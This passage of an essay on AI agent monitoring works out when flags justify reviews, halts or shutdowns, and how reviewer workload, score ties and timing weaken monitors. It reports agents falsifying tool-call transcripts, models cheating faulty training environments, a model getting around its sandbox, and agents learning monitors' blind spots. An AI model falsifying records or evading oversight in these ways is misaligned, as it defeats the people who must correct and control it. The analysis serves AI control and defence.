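Reviewers also make mistakes that rarity doesn't explain. In August 2026 Anthropic described a case from its model training, where automated monitors check training environments (the tasks a model practises on) for faults that reward the model for cheating. The monitors correctly flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

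These flags were on environments, not on agents' actions, but the reviewers faced a similar decision. Faulty environments were also not rare. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems ranging from broken tasks to cheating. Workload is a more likely cause than rarity, because the company was producing environments faster than people could check them. The criteria for dismissing a flag may also have contributed, since Anthropic responded by tightening them.

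Wrongly dismissing a flag can do more damage than leaving it unread, because somebody can return to an unread flag later, whereas a flag marked as false looks settled. Wrong dismissals also lead developers to underestimate the monitor's precision if they calculate it from reviewers' verdicts, and they may then loosen or remove a monitor that was working.

Reviewers also depend on what the software shows them. Anthropic's staff choose what to read from model-written summaries, so they may never see a detail that a summary leaves out. The full transcript is sometimes unreliable too. According to *Embedded Assessments*, agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face falsified the commands and outputs in the record of their tool calls, so a reviewer could have read an entire transcript and still reached the wrong conclusion about what the agents had done.

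### Testing the reviewers

Airports deal with rare targets partly by projecting images of fictional weapons onto scans of real bags. The screener gets practice and immediate feedback, and the airport finds out how many the screener misses. Experiments by Wolfe and colleagues support this approach. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback made people less reluctant to report a target, and the benefit lasted after targets became rare again. Several other attempts to reduce that reluctance failed.

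A company can do the same with synthetic attacks. OpenAI already puts some in front of its reviewers as deliberate tests. If five of Anthropic's 50 weekly cases were planted, the company would need about 12 weeks to estimate a reviewer recall of 80% to within 10 percentage points. The planted cases would have to look real, because reviewers who could recognise a test would score better on tests than on real attacks.

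Planting cases at the start of the pipeline tests every stage at once, but only for attacks that somebody thought of. To find others, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people also review a sample of unflagged cases. A purely random sample would reveal very little at these volumes. Pistillo and colleagues' figures imply that Anthropic's agents produce at least 50 million transcripts a week. If staff read 50 random transcripts a week for a year and found nothing dangerous, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 1 in 870, or nearly 58,000 dangerous transcripts a week.

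The sample therefore has to over-represent riskier work, such as sessions with internet access or unusual permissions. The paper adds that anyone who samples unevenly must weight the results back to the real mix of traffic before quoting an overall rate. For example, if risky sessions make up 1% of traffic but half of the sample, a miss found in a risky session counts about a hundredth as much as one found in an ordinary session.

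Reviewers also need the power to pause the agent, revoke its access or undo its changes. A reviewer who can only see the flag has what the paper calls "accountability without control." The paper recommends placing people at points where they can still change the outcome.

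## How precise does a monitor need to be?

A monitor is precise enough for a given response if responding to its true flags prevents more loss than responding to its false flags causes. A company may reasonably send reviewers flags that are wrong 99.9% of the time, but it would lose money if it halted an expensive job for each one. The required precision therefore depends on the response, and 50% is the right standard only when a true flag prevents as much loss as a false flag causes.

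### The break-even point

Let $P$ be the monitor's precision and $C$ the cost of responding to a false flag. Let $B$ be the net benefit of responding to a true one, which is the harm averted minus whatever the response costs. A response gains $B$ with probability $P$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-P$, so it pays on average when

$$P B > (1-P)\,C$$

Solving for $P$ gives the break-even precision:

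$$P > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that responding to a true flag is worth $50,000. If a person can review a flag for $25, reviewing pays at any precision above 25/50,025, or 0.05%. If the response is to halt a job and a mistaken halt wastes $5,000, the break-even precision is 5,000/55,000, or about 9%. It is 50% only when a false flag costs exactly as much as a true one saves. (Axelsson's limit of half false alarms came from what he thought operators would put up with, which is a separate question.)

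Combining this with the earlier formula for the false-positive rate gives

$$f \leq r \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{B}{C}$$

In the hypothetical fleet, where one action in a million is dangerous and the monitor's recall is 0.9, the monitor can wrongly flag up to 0.18% of harmless actions and still break even if each flag leads to a $25 review. If each flag leads to a $5,000 halt, the limit is 9 in a million. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, reviewing every flag would cost about $1 million a day and save $450,000. This result depends on a guess about $B$, the value of catching a dangerous action. If $B$ were $500,000, the same reviews would save much more than they cost.

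The break-even precision applies to each additional flag, whose chance of being correct can differ greatly from the monitor's average precision. In the earlier example of a monitor with two thresholds, 41% of the flags at the high threshold were correct. Lowering the threshold added 25 true flags and 4,900 false ones, so only 0.5% of the additional flags were correct. At the costs above, the company should halt jobs that pass the high threshold and send the additional flags to reviewers.

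### Responses from a retry to a shutdown

The table uses invented costs and keeps $B$ at $50,000.

| Response | Cost if the flag is false | Break-even precision | False flags worth accepting per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent retry | $0.10 | 0.0002% | 500,000 |
| Ask the user | $2 | 0.004% | 25,000 |
| Have an employee review the transcript | $25 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
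| Halt the job | $5,000 | 9% | 10 |
| Shut down the deployment | $1 million | 95% | 0.05 |

Logging a flag costs even less than a retry, but it prevents nothing unless somebody reads the log.

A less disruptive response, such as a review, can also supply the evidence for a more disruptive one, such as a halt. If a flag has a 0.05% chance of being right, a review has to raise the odds about 200-fold to justify a halt. To meet that standard, a reviewer who recognises 70% of real cases must wrongly escalate no more than about 1 in 290 false flags. This is demanding, which is a reason to put more automated checks before the human reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response, starting with activation probes and ending with an automated investigation.

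A company can also lower the cost of a mistaken halt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. A false alarm then causes some idle time and takes a few minutes of the user's attention. If that costs $50, the break-even precision falls from 9% to 0.1%.

OpenAI makes stopping the default for the most serious alerts in its research systems. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This makes sense if missing an attack would do far more harm than pausing. Someone who keeps a job running only when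 at least 99% sure that the flag is false is treating a missed violation as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity, so an agent might keep working for about an hour before anyone pauses it. Nearly all of that delay comes before the decision to pause, because the system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision.

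Some monitoring systems halt a job without human review. According to the 日本時事新聞 news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models in environments with no internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. An automatic halt needs high precision, and this one can plausibly have it because no legitimate training job should be reaching the internet.

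The table counts only one dangerous action, which makes a shutdown look almost impossible to justify, but a shutdown stops every copy of the agent. If a true flag meant that 100 more such actions were on the way, $B$ would be $5 million and the break-even precision would fall from 95% to 17%. In practice, companies have usually had better evidence than a single flag before stopping a deployment. In 2026, for example, OpenAI paused a whole internal deployment of a long-running model after confirming that the model had got around its sandbox restrictions.

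### Auto mode's block-and-retry rule

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these responses. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if no user is present.

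Auto mode can work with a precision far below 50% because false blocks are cheap, but some blocks cost more than the single retry Anthropic describes. Trębacz and colleagues report that after Auto-review denied seven actions in OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative to four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With that mix, the average denial would cost about $0.91 at the table's prices instead of $0.10, nearly all of it for the user's time. Blocking would still be worthwhile for the fleet, because about one flag in 4,400 would be correct and the break-even precision would be about one in 55,000.

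This assumes that a block prevents the harm. If the agent reached the same outcome by another route half the time, $B$ would halve and the break-even precision would roughly double. The limit on repeated blocks guards against an agent that keeps trying.

Ending a process costs much more than asking a question, so the same rule needs better evidence when no user is present to ask. In the fleet, 1 trajectory in 5,000 is dangerous. Suppose the rule stops half of the dangerous trajectories and a mistaken stop wastes a $5,000 job. The rule is then worth using only if it stops fewer than about 1 in 1,000 harmless trajectories. It would easily meet that limit if its errors were independent, but might not if it repeatedly blocked the same harmless command. If a user is present and attentive, a $2 question would be worth asking even if the rule were triggered in every harmless session.

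A long enough session will also reach the limit of twenty blocks through false alarms alone. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session will accumulate twenty false blocks after about 5,000 classified actions. The equivalent feature in Codex avoids this problem by interrupting the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*. If 1% of reviews end in denial, the last 50 reviews will contain half a denial on average, however long the agent has been running. Codex also lets the user approve one denied action for a single retry, which makes a false denial easier to correct, although the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

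### A fixed number of reviews

So far, we have assumed that the company can review every flag worth reviewing. In practice, it has a limited number of reviewers. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that review capacity, rather than a target for precision, determines where a company sets its threshold.

Suppose the fleet's reviewers can check 1,000 of its 10 million daily actions. Only 10 actions are dangerous, so even a perfect monitor would have a precision of 1% among those 1,000. Requiring 50% precision would make sense only if the company wanted reviewers to stop after 20 cases. The monitor should be judged by how many of the 10 dangerous actions it ranks among the 1,000 most suspicious, the top 0.01%. If it ranks five of them there, recall is 50% and precision is 0.5%. At $25 each, the reviews cost $25,000 a day, so if each catch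 saves $50,000, they pay for themselves with one catch every two days.

AI control is the study of how to deploy an agent safely even if it is trying to cause harm. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) explains that a monitor is useful for control only if it ranks harmful agents as more suspicious than almost all honest ones, because people can usually audit only a small share of what agents do.

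A monitor that gives good yes-or-no answers may still be poor at choosing which actions people should review. One with 90% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate would flag about 40,000 of the fleet's actions. If the reviewers picked 1,000 of those at random, they would see a dangerous action about once every four or five days. To use the reviewers well, the monitor also has to rank the actions it flags.

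Many language-model monitors can't rank that finely because they score each action from 1 to 10. If the monitor gives 1% of harmless actions a 10, then 100,000 actions tie for the 1,000 places. Pramod and colleagues call the share of harmless cases with the maximum score a floor, since no threshold can bring the false-positive rate below it. In their tests, one monitor that read the whole conversation had a floor of 63% on prompt injections. In the harmless cases, the agent had ignored the injected instruction, so the monitor was probably reacting to the instruction itself. When they asked it to judge the agent's actions instead, it caught 99.7% of the injections within their limit of 10% false positives, which is 1,000 times looser than the fleet's limit.

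Reviewers should also consider how much harm each flagged action could do, because ranking flags by probability alone can put them in the wrong order. A flag with a 5% chance of revealing $50,000 of preventable damage is worth $2,500 on average, while one with a 0.1% chance of revealing $10 million is worth $10,000.

### Reviews that use up attention

The $25 price of a review covers the reviewer's time, but each false alarm may also make the reviewer more likely to miss the next dangerous action. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

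Adding flags whose precision is above the break-even level can still reduce the number of dangerous actions caught, if the extra work makes reviewers miss more of them. In an invented example, a team reviews 100 flags a day, six of them true, and recognises 90% of the true ones, or 5.4 a day. Adding 900 weaker flags that contain two more dangerous actions would cost the company another $22,500 a day. The precision of the new flags would be 0.22%, more than four times the break-even level. But if the heavier workload reduced the share that reviewers recognise to 60%, they would catch only 4.8 of the eight dangerous actions a day.

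The formula still works if $C$ includes the attacks that reviewers miss because of the additional false flags. These misses are hard to predict, but a company can estimate them by planting test cases and comparing how many the reviewers recognise at different workloads. Until it has done so, a low break-even precision isn't a good reason to send reviewers everything that passes it.

The same objection applies to blocks. If each retry cost $0.10, the formula would allow the fleet's monitor to block 45% of harmless actions, but an agent that lost almost half its actions would seldom finish anything. Each false block would cost much more than $0.10 long before the rate reached 45%.

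### Harm that nobody can undo

The benefit of a response also depends on when it comes. If only a share $u$ of the harm is still preventable or repairable by the time somebody responds, the break-even precision becomes

$$\frac{C}{C+uB}$$

For a $25 review with $B$ at $50,000, the precision needed to make the review worthwhile rises from 0.05% to about 5% if 99% of the harm is already beyond repair. If an agent has published a trade secret, the share of harm that can still be prevented, $u$, may be zero, and then no level of precision justifies the review for that incident alone. The review may still be worthwhile because the company can learn from it how to prevent the next incident.

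Pramod and colleagues measured the interval from an agent's first harmful commitment to the tool call that completed the attack. The median was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and two messages for prompt injections. An agent can produce two messages long before a person opens an alert, so only an automatic block or hold will be fast enough for attacks like these.

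In their tests, however, early flags were a bigger problem than late ones. On the split-up tasks, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the harmful transcripts, but their first flag fell inside the interval in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Blocking the agent at that point would still have stopped the attack, but a reviewer who opened the transcript then might have seen nothing clearly wrong and dismissed the flag. A monitor therefore needs better timing if a person reviews its flags than if it blocks actions automatically.

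It is reasonable to block irreversible actions on weak evidence, provided that a mistaken block does little harm. Anthropic says its classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies," such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. These blocks depend on the type of action and hardly at all on how likely it is to be harmful. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

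When the stakes are high enough, a change can be worth reviewing even if the monitor hasn't flagged it. If a change could cause $50 million of preventable damage, a $25 review breaks even at a precision of one in two million, which is below the fleet's base rate. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice assumes careful reading rather than the kind of approval most testers gave in Anthropic's study.

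### Is it worth waiting for more evidence?

Operations researchers studied a similar decision for computer break-ins. In *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) start from the base-rate problem and calculate how long a firm should wait after an alarm before acting on it.

The best policy takes into account the costs of all future periods and is hard to implement, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" one. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one and did better than rules that firms often use, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms. Auto mode's rule of three blocks in a row is roughly an m-strike policy, but the simulations concerned human users of a computer system and don't show how well such a rule works for agents.

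A small calculation shows why waiting can help even when acting already pays. Suppose a flagged job has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the values are still $50,000 and $5,000. Halting it now is worth $6,000 on average:

$$0.2 \times 50{,}000 - 0.8 \times 5{,}000 = 6{,}000$$

The company could instead wait for a further check that catches 80% of dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, and halt the job only if the check flags it. If no damage occurs in the meantime, this is worth $7,200:

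$$0.16 \times 50{,}000 - 0.16 \times 5{,}000 = 7{,}200$$

Waiting is better here because it avoids most of the mistaken halts. But if more than 15% of the dangerous jobs did their damage during the wait, halting immediately would be better.

The result therefore applies to agents when later actions provide new, reasonably independent evidence and the damage either builds up slowly or can be repaired. Gradual copying of files may meet these conditions, but deleting a database doesn't.

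A company can also pause an agent, which is often better than waiting because the company can investigate without giving the agent time to do harm. Pausing most agents for ten minutes causes little disruption, much less than suspending a customer or an employee on a suspicion.

Adjusting the detector may help more than waiting does. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) found that policies that change the detector's settings had significantly lower costs than waiting policies for a detector with fixed settings.

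### Agents that adapt to the monitor

These calculations treat recall and the base rate as fixed. An attacker who knows about the monitor can lower both by attacking less often and choosing attacks that the monitor misses. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) criticizes ordinary cost-benefit methods for setting up detectors because they assume that hackers do not react to the settings. It finds that firms usually had lower costs when they used game theory to anticipate the hackers' reactions.

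Deterrence can be worth more than detection. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* models hackers who weigh what they could gain against the risk of getting caught. In this model, a detector deters hackers and benefits the firm only if its recall is above a critical level, which depends on the hackers' gains and costs. Below that level, the detector encourages them and leaves the firm worse off.

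Precision is a misleading measure of a monitor's value. Suppose a fleet's monitor raises nine true flags and nine false ones a day, for a precision of 50%, and misses one dangerous action. If it then deters nine-tenths of the dangerous actions, it will catch 0.9 a day and miss 0.1. Its precision will fall to 9%, although the fleet has become much safer. Suppose instead that the agents still attempt 10 dangerous actions a day but have learned to hide most of them, so that recall drops to 9%. The monitor still catches 0.9 a day with a precision of 9%, but it misses 9.1. The flags look the same in both cases, so the company needs other evidence to distinguish them, such as tests with new attacks or incidents that people discover independently.

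These models of hackers may apply only partly to AI agents. A person who plants prompt injections may well give up if the injections keep failing, but an agent that misunderstands which files it may delete has no attack to give up. An agent can still adapt without a hidden goal, since one that persistently pursues its task may treat each block as an obstacle. OpenAI warned in July that a model working over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around it.

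Game theory is also harder to use. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan note that it requires estimates of what attackers gain and lose, whereas the ordinary method needs only an estimate of how often they attack. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what a misaligned model would gain from an attack or lose by getting caught. A company can still use the break-even formula, but for agents that might adapt, it should use recall measured on attacks designed to evade the monitor, and remeasure it whenever the model or the monitor changes.
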